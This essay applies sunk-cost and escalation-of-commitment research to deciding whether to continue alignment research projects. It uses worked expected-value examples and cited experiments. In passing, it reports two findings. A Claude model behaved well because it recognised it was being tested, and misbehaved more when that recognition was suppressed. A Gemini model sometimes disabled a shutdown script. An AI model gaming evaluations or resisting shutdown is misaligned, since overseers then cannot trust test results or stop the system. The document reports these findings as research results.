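# Escalation of commitment and sunk-cost reasoning in alignment research projects

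## What escalation of commitment is and why alignment research is exposed to it

Escalation of commitment is continued or increased investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in business. In their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman describe senior bank managers who hold on to loans that have gone bad, and basketball teams that keep fielding their top draft picks longer than the players' performance justifies. People can invest time, labour and emotional energy as well as money, so the concept also applies to scientific research. A researcher whose project has disappointed for months has to choose, as the bankers do, between investing more and moving on.

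A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue something because of that cost alone. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate it with two friends who have tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest and the other paid twelve dollars. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides to stay home, but the buyer insists on going to avoid wasting the money. The twelve dollars are gone whether he goes or not, and the blizzard is just as unpleasant for him as for his friend.

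Sunk-cost effects and escalation overlap, but either can occur without the other. The man with the twelve-dollar ticket has no failing project, and a researcher may persist with a failing project for reasons unrelated to the months already spent. Kelly and Milkman list several causes of escalation. One is self-justification, the desire to prove to oneself that the original choice was right. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students who felt responsible for a decision that had turned out badly invested more in it than students whose decision had turned out well. People also notice evidence for their choice more readily than evidence against it, take risks to avoid accepting a loss, and worry about looking inconsistent to others. Sunk cost is one influence among these, and the remedy depends on which of them is causing the escalation. Telling a researcher to forget the past eight months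 will do little good if they are persisting because of a promise to a funder.

Kelly and Milkman use "escalation" only for cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise. Others use it for any further investment after signs of failure. This wider sense suits research better because researchers seldom have such conclusive evidence when they decide whether to continue. It also leaves open whether a particular escalation was a mistake.

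### The rule for continuing or stopping

Economic theory has a standard answer to the question of when to stop: only costs and benefits still to come should count. Take the chance that the project succeeds, multiply it by the value of success, and subtract the remaining cost. Then do the same for the best alternative. Continue only if

p₁V₁ − c₁ > p₂V₂ − c₂

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a successful result and c the cost still to pay. The left side describes the current project. The right side is its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time and resources.

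Suppose a project is eight months old and needs four more months, with a 20% chance of a result the researcher values at 100. A new project would also take four months and has a 40% chance of a result valued at 60. Both need the same amount of time from now, so the researcher should switch, because the expected value of switching is 0.4 × 60 = 24 and that of continuing is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The eight months already worked don't affect this comparison. Switching wastes them, but continuing has an 80% chance of wasting them too, along with the four additional months.

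Remaining time does count. If the old project needed only two more months, and each month of the researcher's time were worth m, continuing would be worth 20 − 2m and switching 24 − 4m. Continuing would then be better whenever m was greater than 2. So it can be right to finish a nearly finished project because little work remains. Past work may also rightly affect the estimates, for instance if it has taught the researcher something about the chance of success.

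### Progress decisions and utilization decisions

Experiments on sunk cost have mixed two different situations. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, distinguish them by whether the benefit requires further investment and whether it is available yet. In a utilization decision, the person has already made the full investment and can have the benefit immediately, and only has to decide whether, or how much, to use it. In a progress decision, the benefit arrives only on successful completion, which requires further investment, so stopping forfeits whatever has been invested so far.

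Arkes and Blumer tested both. For the first, they asked students to imagine buying a $100 ski trip and then a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more, before discovering that both fell on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip. For the second, students played the president of an airline company that had completed 90% of a project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget. When the company had not yet started the project, only 10 of 60 would have begun it. Because the first plane was also nearly finished, the comparison cannot separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to completion.

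Whether to continue an alignment project in its eighth month is a progress decision. The project may leave some usable code behind, but a half-tested training method is of little use to anyone until the team puts more months into it. Research also involves utilization decisions, as when a team builds an expensive analysis tool and, like the skier, chooses it for the next problem because it was expensive.

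Psychologists report the strength of such effects as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. At d = 0.5, the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the people in the other. Roth and colleagues pooled 100 samples and found d = 0.50 for sunk costs overall. The effect was 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. Time made a clearer difference. In utilization decisions, the effect weakened as more time passed after the payment, but in progress decisions it was stronger after a long delay. Researchers mostly invest time, whereas these findings concern money, because Roth and colleagues excluded studies of invested time unless the studies put an hourly price on it.

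The plane story also points to a weakness in the decision rule, which depends on estimates that may be too optimistic for a project already under way. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who read that the project was 90% complete gave it 41 out of 100 on average, and those who read that it had not begun gave it 34. Arkes and Blumer did not know whether the optimism encouraged the spending or followed from it. Either way, an error of seven points would reverse the example above by raising the old project's chance from 20% to 27%, against 24% for the alternative. The researcher would then continue the old project, sincerely believing they had followed the rule.

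### What makes failure hard to see in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Its progress is harder to measure than progress in AI capabilities, where researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and score it again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, draw this contrast in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will act against its developers' intentions, but they cannot safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and wait to see. So they test substitutes, such as a model's honesty under questioning, and then judge how much the results imply about deployed models. Experts can reasonably disagree about that judgement. Bowkis and colleagues include choosing research directions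 among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and the decision rule is meant to guide that choice.

Other sciences have recovered from long attachments to wrong ideas. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Scientists correct such errors most readily when hypotheses are easy to test, but in alignment the decisive test might be deploying a dangerous system.

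The difficulty varies across the field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, so researchers working on one of them can find out fairly soon whether a method helps. The paper still treats these measurements as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that benchmark performance is an insufficient basis for alignment, which concerns what systems must not do as well as what they can do.

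A good score can also be wrong. When the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for alignment, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The case appears in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), an essay by a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network.

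The same team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones a person can recognise. The researchers reduced the error in this re-expression, but they did not know how low it had to be before the method became useful, so they could not tell from a lower error whether the approach was working. They later felt that in six months of this they had learned little about the question that had drawn them to the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that the field still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation.

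Many of the systems that alignment research is meant for do not exist yet. The DeepMind team thinks it can rarely study its real goal directly, because that goal concerns future models that will differ from today's in many ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks: nobody can have decisive evidence about how hard it is to make such systems safe until someone has built sufficiently capable ones. A researcher with disappointing results can therefore always say that the method needs a stronger model than the one available. This is sometimes true, but it also attributes the setback to something outside the project, and Kelly and Milkman report that escalation is more pronounced when people can do that.

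Strong baselines are also scarce. A baseline is the simple method that a new one has to beat. Without one, a project can show respectable results for a long time even though a simpler method would have done better. The DeepMind team admits to a bias towards "fancy" techniques and has seen complicated methods lose to simple ones. But it started with a simple method when it investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. After they clarified the prompt, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

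The baseline helps to estimate the right-hand side of the decision rule. Barez and colleagues recommend that funders estimate how much safety a large investment in interpretability would add compared with other uses of the same resources. Training just one type of analysis tool on a mid-sized language model can take thousands of hours of processor time. Such an estimate is largely guesswork, though, because different methods pursue different objectives and there is no shared measure for comparing them.

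The importance of a project's goal adds to the pressure to continue it. *Desire for a positive moral self-regard exacerbates escalation of commitment* (Schaumberg and Wiltermuth, 2014) reports three experiments in which people escalated more often when a failing initiative aimed to help others in need than when it aimed to benefit themselves. The evidence indicates that the difference comes from a wish to keep seeing oneself as a good person. It is reasonable to infer that the same holds for people who believe their research may help prevent a catastrophe, since dropping a project can feel to them like abandoning the cause.

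The arithmetic doesn't support that feeling. If both projects serve the same goal, making the goal ten times as important raises the old project's value from 20 to 200 and the new one's from 24 to 240. The new project is still better, and staying with the old one now gives up 40 instead of 4.

The DeepMind team believes that many alignment researchers err towards "persisting too long on unproductive threads". This is the opinion of one experienced group in one branch of the field. Its members disagree about how much room to leave for curiosity-driven work, which they accept has sometimes been highly fruitful.

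## When continuing a struggling project is the right choice

A researcher persists too long if they continue a project when the evidence they have, or could easily get, suggests their time would be better spent on something else. The outcome doesn't show whether they made this mistake, because a project with a 20% chance of success will probably fail even if it is the best option available, and a poor choice can still succeed.

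Persistence alone does not show that sunk costs are the cause. Gwern Branwen's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an account of an experiment in which Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) confronted nursing mice with a male intruder. Some mothers had raised eight pups for eight days and still had all of them. Others had raised only four. A third group had raised eight, but the experimenters had taken four away a few hours earlier. If past effort drove the defence, the third group should have been as aggressive as the first. But these mothers defended their litters no more fiercely than those that had only ever had four, so their aggression depended on the pups they could still lose.

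A researcher can compare their decision with that of an imaginary colleague who takes over the project today. The colleague inherits the code, the notes, the skills, the time left on the grant and full knowledge of what has failed, but has never worked on the project. If the colleague would stop and the researcher wouldn't, the researcher's history with the project is influencing the decision in a way that its prospects don't justify. The comparison only works if the colleague inherits everything, because they would be too optimistic without knowing about the failed attempts and too pessimistic without the code.

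Whether continuing is right also depends on whose costs and benefits count. Branwen points out that the British government privately considered Concorde, the supersonic airliner, a commercial disaster, but that political and legal obstacles kept the British and French governments from pulling out. Continuing can suit the people in charge while wasting the public's money. A project can likewise help a researcher's career while doing little for alignment, so the test here is whether continuing serves the research goal.

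### When past work is evidence about the future

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people are right to consider sunk costs in many situations, because past spending carries information, affects reputations, and uses up limited money and time.

The argument from information depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a project succeeds in the next period given that it hasn't succeeded yet. In a passage Branwen quotes, McAfee and his colleagues note that the amount already invested is irrelevant only if this rate is exactly constant. A long history is a reason to continue if the rate rises as work accumulates, and a reason to stop if it falls. They think greater investment usually means success is closer, which is plausible for a building but much less so for a research method that may not work at all.

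Suppose a method is either workable, in which case each month of work has a 15% chance of success, or hopeless. At the start the researcher thinks the two equally likely, so the chance of success in the first month is half of 15%, or 7.5%. Now imagine 100 such projects, 50 of them workable. After six months about 31 have succeeded. The 69 still running consist of 19 workable ones and 50 hopeless ones, so the chance that any one of them is workable has dropped to 27%, and the chance of success next month to about 4.1%. After twelve months only 7 of the remaining 57 are workable, and the chance is about 1.9%. In general, after n failed months the chance that the method is workable is

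0.85ⁿ / (0.85ⁿ + 1)

If success is worth 100 and the best other use of a month is worth 3, the researcher should continue as long as the chance of success in the next month exceeds 3%. That chance is 3.2% after eight failed months and 2.8% after nine, so they should stop after nine. The first few failures each lower the chance, but not enough to justify stopping.

How long it makes sense to continue depends on the researcher's initial confidence. Someone who began 80% sure that the method was workable would be right, given that estimate, to continue for eighteen months. If their starting estimates differ, two people can watch the same failures and disagree about stopping without either being swayed by sunk costs. They should start by discussing those estimates.

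Failure is weaker evidence against a method when success would have been slow anyway. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being workable, and a workable method succeeds in only 5% of months. A year of failure would then lower the monthly chance of success from 2.5% to about 1.8%. A researcher who thinks a method needs a stronger model than today's is in a similar position. Poor results barely count against the method, but for the same reason, another month of work on today's model is unlikely to produce good ones. The researcher can therefore reasonably believe in the method and still have little reason to work on it now.

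A project with known stages can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting. Suppose a team is building a detector for deceptive answers in four stages, which are collecting examples, labelling them, training the detector and testing it on new models. Each stage costs 10 and has a 70% chance of working. The finished detector is worth 100, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. With one stage left, the expected value of continuing is 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. With two left it is 0.7 × 60 − 10 = 32, and with three left it is 12.4. With all four left it is −1.3, so starting would have been a slight mistake, but continuing is right once the first stage has worked.

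Completing a stage raises the value of continuing. Three months spent on a stage that still doesn't work add nothing to it. It also matters when the hard stages come. Suppose the first three stages each had a 95% chance of working and the final test only 28%. The overall chance at the start would again be 24%, but completing three stages would raise it only to 28%, compared with 70% in the first version. Many alignment projects probably look more like this second version, since a team can usually collect data and train a detector, but it is less certain that the detector will work on models unlike those it was trained on.

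### Other reasons to give weight to the past

McAfee and colleagues also argue, in passages Branwen reproduces, that a large loss suggests a project's returns vary widely, and that wide variation makes the option of continuing more valuable. For example, two projects might each need 25 more units of cost. One will certainly yield 20, so it isn't worth finishing. The other has a 20% chance of yielding 100, so its average yield is also 20, but a first step costing 5 will show whether it will succeed. The researcher can spend the 5, then spend the other 20 only if the first step shows that the project will succeed. That plan is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) − 5 = 11 on average.

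The option argument for continuing is arithmetically sound, but the gain comes entirely from stopping if the first step goes badly, so a researcher who would carry on regardless loses it. A large research setback usually lowers the expected result as well as widening the range of possible results. The argument therefore supports a short, informative next step, but not another year of the same work.

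Limited time can also justify continuing. Suppose a research fellow has four months left. If no other project could be finished in that time, continuing the current one is the best use of it, even with a 20% chance of success. McAfee and his colleagues are right that limited time makes people less willing to switch when they have already put more work into a project, but the reason to continue is the time remaining rather than the work already done. A colleague who inherited the project and its deadline would make the same choice, and would choose differently if the funder offered an extension.

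McAfee and colleagues argue that a reputation for finishing projects can make joint work possible, because a collaborator will put months into a project only if they expect their partner to stay with it. This is a good reason to keep a promise that others are relying on, but a poor one when all the partners would privately prefer to stop, since they can release one another. People may also keep investing to hide a bad choice and appear more able than they are, which can be rational for them but doesn't help the research.

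*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) argues that past spending can stand in for reasons the decision-maker has forgotten. Someone who would only have started an expensive project on strong grounds can infer from the expense that the grounds were strong. The paper's experiment gives this some support. In the ordinary version of the task, participants were less willing to complete a project the more they had spent on it. When the experimenters limited what participants could remember, higher spending made them more willing to complete it. The argument applies only to reasons that have really been forgotten. A researcher who can reread the original proposal doesn't need to infer its reasoning from the amount spent, and what the project has shown since may have overtaken those reasons.

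Branwen also argues that persisting with a project can help people learn. A program that always picks the most promising project but, as people do, overrates new ones would avoid the sunk-cost error but never finish anything, because something better would always seem to be coming along. Felix Hoeffler, an economist whose 2008 paper Branwen cites, proposed that people's attachment to sunk costs makes them forgo some immediate gain but helps them learn faster what their choices are worth. A researcher who drops every project halfway never discovers whether the ideas they gave a 40% chance succeed 40% of the time, and a completed negative result can save others the trouble of trying.

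Branwen lists findings that fit this account. In several experiments the sunk-cost effect weakened or vanished when participants could learn from repeated decisions, and people waited for more data before giving up when feedback was noisy. A sensible learner would show both patterns. But the account doesn't cover every case. The man who drives through a blizzard because he paid for his ticket learns no more at the game than his friend would with a free one. In the workable-or-hopeless example, the researcher also learns less over time. The first six failures lower the chance that the method is workable by 23 percentage points, and the next six lower it by 15. A researcher who continues in order to learn should be able to say what they expect to learn in the next month.

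Branwen finds little evidence that the sunk-cost effect harms individuals. One study in the essay used a 34-item index of bad outcomes, such as bankruptcy, missed flights and bounced cheques. Resistance to sunk costs correlated only weakly with the index, at 0.13 after allowing for people's general decision-making style. Another study found that professors who reasoned about such problems as economists recommend earned higher salaries, even in biology and the humanities, although nobody knows whether the reasoning was the cause. Neither study followed research projects. A researcher can lose two years to a dead end without experiencing the kinds of outcomes in the index, so the weak correlation is little evidence that the effect is harmless in research.

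The success stories are even weaker evidence. McAfee and his colleagues mention Columbus, who sailed on when his crew wanted to turn home, and Jeff Bezos, who kept Amazon going through losses of $1.4 billion. People rarely tell such stories about the captains and founders who persisted just as hard and failed, so these two cases can't show how often persistence succeeds.

### What changing direction costs

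A researcher who changes projects has to read a new literature, set up new experiments and lose some hard-won skill. Branwen makes the general point that the more people lose by switching, the less often they should do it. In the earlier numerical example, staying would be better if inexperience reduced the new project's chance of success from 40% to below 33%.

The largest attempt to measure how much impact researchers lose by changing direction is *Adaptability and the pivot penalty in science and technology* (Hill and colleagues, 2025), which analysed millions of papers and patents across whole fields of science. For papers, it compared the journals each one cites with those the same researcher had cited before, on a scale from 0 (the same journals in the same proportions) to 1 (no journals in common). About 7% of the papers closest to the researcher's previous work were among the 5% most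 cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away.

Hill and colleagues call this drop the pivot penalty. They found it across fields and career stages, and it has grown over the past five decades. People may change direction when their work is already going badly, which could explain the penalty, so the team also studied outside shocks that push researchers out of an area or pull them into a new one, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The penalty was still substantial in those cases.

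An evaluator for The Unjournal, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but raised other possible explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changing preferences among journals. The evaluator also questioned using journals where fields might have worked better, and thought the paper explored the benefits of pivoting too little. Citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, and a newcomer's paper may attract few of them partly because the author is unknown in the field.

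Evidence from the start of scientific careers suggests that changing fields has disadvantages beyond lost reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes face a penalty in admissions if they are changing discipline, even before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely than other students to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful research.

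By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) compares the citations of scientists' early and late papers and finds that those who changed direction more were more likely to have improved. Both results can be true if the first papers after a move do badly but later ones, written once the researcher has settled in, do well. Moving may also not account for all of the improvement, since scientists with disappointing early papers have the most room to improve and may be the ones who move.

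None of these studies compares researchers who left a failing project with similar researchers who stayed, which is the comparison a struggling researcher needs. They also measure moves between areas, whereas most changes of project are much smaller. Someone who switches from one method of detecting deception in language models to another will cite much the same literature and keep most of their skills. The pivot penalty is therefore a weak reason to avoid changing methods within alignment research, though it is a fair warning to a biologist about to enter the field or an interpretability researcher about to take up AI law.

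### Stubborn researchers and the health of a field

Continuing a struggling project can be good for the field even when it is the wrong choice for the individual researcher. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that science needs some people to keep working on approaches that look unpromising, and he uses research on stomach ulcers as an example. Doctors had suggested since the nineteenth century that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. For decades afterwards, most researchers concentrated on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually showed that a bacterium is the main cause of ulcers and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

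Zollman built a simple model of this kind of mistake, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests it. A group of scientists chooses repeatedly between two methods. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 50.1%, but the scientists don't know which is better. In each round, every scientist tries the method they currently prefer 1,000 times, then uses the rules of probability to revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

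If everyone comes to prefer the worse method, nobody tries the better one, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. A single unlucky run can cause this in a group where everyone sees everyone's results. In a sparsely connected group, a few scientists don't see the bad result, keep trying the better method and eventually persuade the rest. Zollman found that stubbornness can also keep the better method in use, because scientists with strong initial beliefs don't abandon a method after one discouraging result. The field benefits from this disagreement if it is temporary, but when he combined stubborn scientists with poor communication, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

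Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with a wider range of settings and found that sparse communication helps only on hard problems. With ten scientists and a better method that succeeds 51% of the time, the sparse group's advantage was under two percentage points, and at 52.5% it was zero. Sparse communication also helped larger groups less. With 100 scientists working on Zollman's original problem, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the sparse group found it in all of them, but the sparse group took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

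Their criticism weakens the case for isolation more than the case for stubbornness. They argue that when good data are scarce, it makes little sense to hide data from people. They think it is better for some researchers to keep investigating both methods even when one looks worse, or for the field to demand more evidence before it drops a method. Temporary diversity was needed in all the models they discuss, but they caution that nobody knows which real communities these models resemble.

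Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined the medical literature and concluded that researchers had abandoned the bacterial hypothesis of ulcers before Palmer published. They don't dispute that the abandonment was premature. But if they are right, Palmer's influential study did not cause it, and the episode poorly fits a model in which bad luck spreads through a network.

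Alignment research may well be hard in the relevant sense, with small groups, few clear results and rival methods that are difficult to tell apart. But whether the argument supports an individual researcher's persistence depends on how many others are pursuing the same approach, since one more person persisting with a popular method adds no diversity. It also requires the researcher to be honest about failures. Zollman's scientists keep testing, report every result and eventually change their minds, whereas a researcher who explains away each failure deprives the field of the evidence their persistence was supposed to produce. A funder is usually better placed than the researcher to judge whether an approach needs another person to keep working on it.

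### Quitting too early

In the model, premature abandonment is also easy to overlook. While a team that persists with a bad method keeps collecting evidence against it, a team that drops a good one stops collecting evidence and may learn of the mistake only when somebody else succeeds.

Budgets can lead people to abandon a project that is worth continuing. Chip Heath (1995), in *Escalation and de-escalation of commitment in response to sunk costs*, proposed that people set a mental budget for a project and track their spending against it. In his experiments, people refused to invest further once they had spent the budget, even when the next expense would have paid for itself. They tended to overspend when they had set no budget or when expenses were hard to track.

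Suppose a project is budgeted for six months at 20 per month, and its result would be worth 150. After six months, the team needs two more, with a 60% chance of success. Continuing costs 40 and has an expected return of 90, so it is the right choice unless another project offers a net gain of more than 50. But the total cost would now be 160, and a team that compares this with the 150 the result is worth will stop. That team is also letting sunk costs affect its decision, but towards stopping rather than continuing. Baliga and Ely saw the same pattern in the ordinary version of their experiment, where higher past spending made people less willing to complete a project. The pull towards continuing seems to be stronger on average, since Roth and colleagues' pooled results for progress decisions showed a clear effect in that direction, but individual cases go both ways.

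A past mistake can also make the next decision worse. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, gave 126 managers who make decisions about new products a scenario in which their company had spent €15.68 million on an airbag sensor and needed another €3 million to launch it. Forecasts for profit, sales and market share all fell well short of the company's targets, so the managers should have recommended stopping. Beforehand, each manager had read about an earlier project, a brake sensor. Half were told that they had backed its launch and that it had failed. The others were told that they had advised against launching and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product.

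Managers who had supposedly quit too early were about 1.2 points more inclined, on an 11-point scale, to fund the failing airbag sensor. The effect was small to moderate, and the type of past mistake explained little of the variation between managers. Overall, 47% of managers recommended continuing.

In a second experiment, 176 managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They chose between launching a self-repairing concrete, forecast to be worth $1.16 million, and selling the technology for $1.10 million. Whichever they chose, the experimenters told them it had turned out badly. They then returned to an adhesive project whose forecast had dropped to $1.17 million, and which they could sell for $1.8 million. Again, managers who had given up the concrete were more inclined to continue the failing project than those who had launched it, by about 0.7 points. Overall, 64% of the managers recommended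 continuing. Because the managers chose which mistake to make, the two groups may have differed from the start. But naturally persistent managers would tend to launch the concrete, and the group that launched it persisted less with the adhesive, so this self-selection would hide the effect more than create it.

Nickel and colleagues expected regret to explain the result. Managers who feared they would regret stopping persisted more, and those who feared they would regret continuing persisted less. But the type of past mistake did not reliably change either fear across the whole group. It did so only among managers with particular motivational styles. For example, those strongly oriented towards gains had a greater fear of regretting a decision to stop if they had previously quit too early. Neither experiment included managers with no past mistake, so it is impossible to tell whether quitting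 too early makes people persist more later, persisting too long makes them persist less, or both.

An earlier project gives a researcher evidence about the present one if both relied on the same method, or if the researcher misjudged both in the same way. In the second experiment, the concrete project gave no evidence about the adhesive project, because the two options for the concrete were almost equal in value, every choice led to bad news, and the two products were unrelated.

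## Money, time and effort already spent, and nearness to completion

Past spending is the most familiar explanation for escalation, but its effect is hard to isolate because projects that have spent a lot are usually also closer to completion. In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft problem, 85% of students would have finished a plane inferior to a rival's, but only 17% would have started one. Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to the money already invested, but the plane students would have finished was also 90% complete.

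Arkes and Blumer tested one other explanation, that students rejected the unstarted plane because it would cost only $1 million and they expected a cheap plane to be a poor one. Another group read the same story with the cost raised to $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 chose to build it. Price therefore doesn't explain the result, but progress still might, because this group's project had not begun either.

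People who defend real projects also confuse money already spent with nearness to completion. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Sasser, who argued in 1981 that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway "at this late stage of development" would waste the funds already invested. The late stage was a good reason to continue if it meant that little work remained, but the funds already invested were not a reason, because stopping would not recover them.

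### Experiments that separate spending from progress

Roth and colleagues report that participants in a 1990 experiment by Howard Garland became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent went up. That share also indicates how far a project has got, so the result could reflect either money spent or nearness to completion. In 1993 Garland and Donald Conlon compared the effects of the two in a research and development scenario, and progress, rather than money spent, seemed to keep people investing. Their follow-up, *Too Close to Quit* (1998), repeated the comparison with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion strongly affected their intentions to invest, and the typical sunk-cost effect did not appear.

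Boehne and Paese reached the same result in 2000 with an experiment that varied the two factors independently. Participants read about a project with either low or high sunk costs that was either 10% or 90% complete. Ting (2009) reports in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* that people were willing to invest more when the project was 90% complete but not when it was 10% complete, and that the amount already spent made no difference. This greater willingness to continue because a project seems nearly finished is called the completion effect.

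Participants in some older experiments were told how much a company had spent but not how far it had got. Ting also concludes that they may have taken high spending as a sign that the end was near. If so, spending influenced them only as a clue to progress.

Preferring to finish nearly complete projects is often sensible, because less remains to be spent on them. To show that nearness itself distorts decisions, an experimenter has to keep the remaining spending and rewards the same. Ting did this with a bingo cage. On each of 30 rounds, 186 students could pay points to draw balls in search of one winning ball. Some students began each round with ten balls in the cage, while others began with fifteen but could draw the first five for free. After five unsuccessful free draws, the second group faced the same ten balls, prices and prize as the first.

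The students who had drawn five balls for free then paid for 5.3 draws on average, compared with 4.8 in the other group. They were also more likely to continue after the seventh paid draw, when each further draw cost more than it was worth on average. Sunk cost can't explain the difference, because the free draws had given them progress but cost them nothing. The difference was small, though, and the points had no cash value.

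In the same experiment, students who paid higher prices made fewer draws, an average of 4.8 compared with 5.3 for those who paid less. Ting takes this as evidence that sunk costs reduce escalation once people know their progress. But the expensive draws were also worse bargains. The first draw returned an average of 130% of its price at the higher price and 340% at the lower one, so the students may have been reacting to the price of the next draw rather than to what they had already spent.

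### When finishing becomes the goal

Garland and Conlon explain the completion effect by goal substitution, in which finishing a project gradually replaces its original purpose. A company starts building a plane to make a profit, but near the end its managers are working to get the plane built. This would explain why news of a better rival has so little influence on them, since the rival reduces the plane's likely profit but doesn't stop the company from finishing it.

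The same substitution can happen in alignment projects. A team might set out to learn whether a training method makes models more honest, and a year later be working mainly to finish the software and the paper. They could finish both even if a result made the method less useful.

People may also value the goal itself more as they get closer to it. In a second experiment, Ting offered 151 students a coffee mug for solving enough word puzzles. Some students were put about halfway to the mug and others about two thirds or three quarters of the way, by varying how many of the first puzzles were easy and how many solutions earned a mug. The students then drew a rectangle to represent the mug, as an indirect measure of how much they valued it, before deciding whether to go on to a word search. The rectangles averaged 11.3 square inches among students who were halfway and 14.4 among those who were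 three quarters of the way. After statistical adjustment, the students who were three quarters of the way also spent longer on the word search, at 17.5 minutes compared with 13.4 for those who were halfway.

The extra time is weak evidence of a mistake. Students who were three quarters of the way needed about ten more words, and those who were halfway needed almost twenty, so the first group had a better chance of winning and more reason to keep trying. The rectangles are more interesting because the mug was the same for everyone, but the size of a drawing is a crude measure of value.

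If both findings apply to research, researchers nearing the end of a project may overestimate two parts of the decision rule, the chance of success and the value of the result. Students in Arkes and Blumer's study gave the nearly finished plane a better chance of success, and Ting's students seem to have valued a closer prize more. Small errors in both estimates can change a decision. In the first section's example, the old project had a 20% chance of a result worth 100, so its expected value was 20, compared with 24 for the alternative. A researcher who puts the chance at 22% and the value at 110 gets 24.2 for the old project and continues it.

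### How much the money itself matters

The completion experiments seem to conflict with the pooled results of Roth and colleagues. They found an average effect of d = 0.44 for progress decisions (62 samples, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62) and d = 0.58 for utilization decisions (38 samples, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.80). They report 98 effect sizes in their abstract and 100 in their results section.

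Much of the conflict comes from what the averages measure. Roth and colleagues used the effects that each study reported, and they warn that other influences may have contributed, especially in progress decisions. Some of the 0.44 may therefore be a completion effect, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all of it to completion. Samples from studies that had not controlled for confounding factors tended to show smaller effects, whereas we would expect larger ones if poor controls were producing the result. That tendency fell just short of statistical significance, and the category covered confounding factors in general, not just completion.

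Decisions about whether to use something already bought give a cleaner test of sunk-cost reasoning because nothing remains to be completed. At Ohio University's theatre, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people to buy season tickets either the full $15 or a price reduced by $2 or $7. They left six people out of the analysis because they had come as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those in each discount group used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably.

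This is the best-known field evidence for sunk costs, but it is fragile. The difference over the first five plays was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction and so has a lower threshold. Larger field studies have had mixed results. Roth and colleagues cite one at a pizza buffet, where people who paid full price ate more slices than those who paid half, and one in Zambia, where the price households paid for a water purifier had no consistent effect on how much they used it.

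Overall, the evidence suggests that money already spent influences people's choices on average. Its influence on decisions about an unfinished project is much less certain when people know how complete the project is.

### Whether economic training helps

Many alignment researchers have heard of the sunk-cost fallacy, but that may not protect them from it. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses showed the effect as strongly as those who had not. Roth and colleagues classed business students and managers as familiar with economic decisions, compared them with everyone else, and found no reliable difference in either kind of decision.

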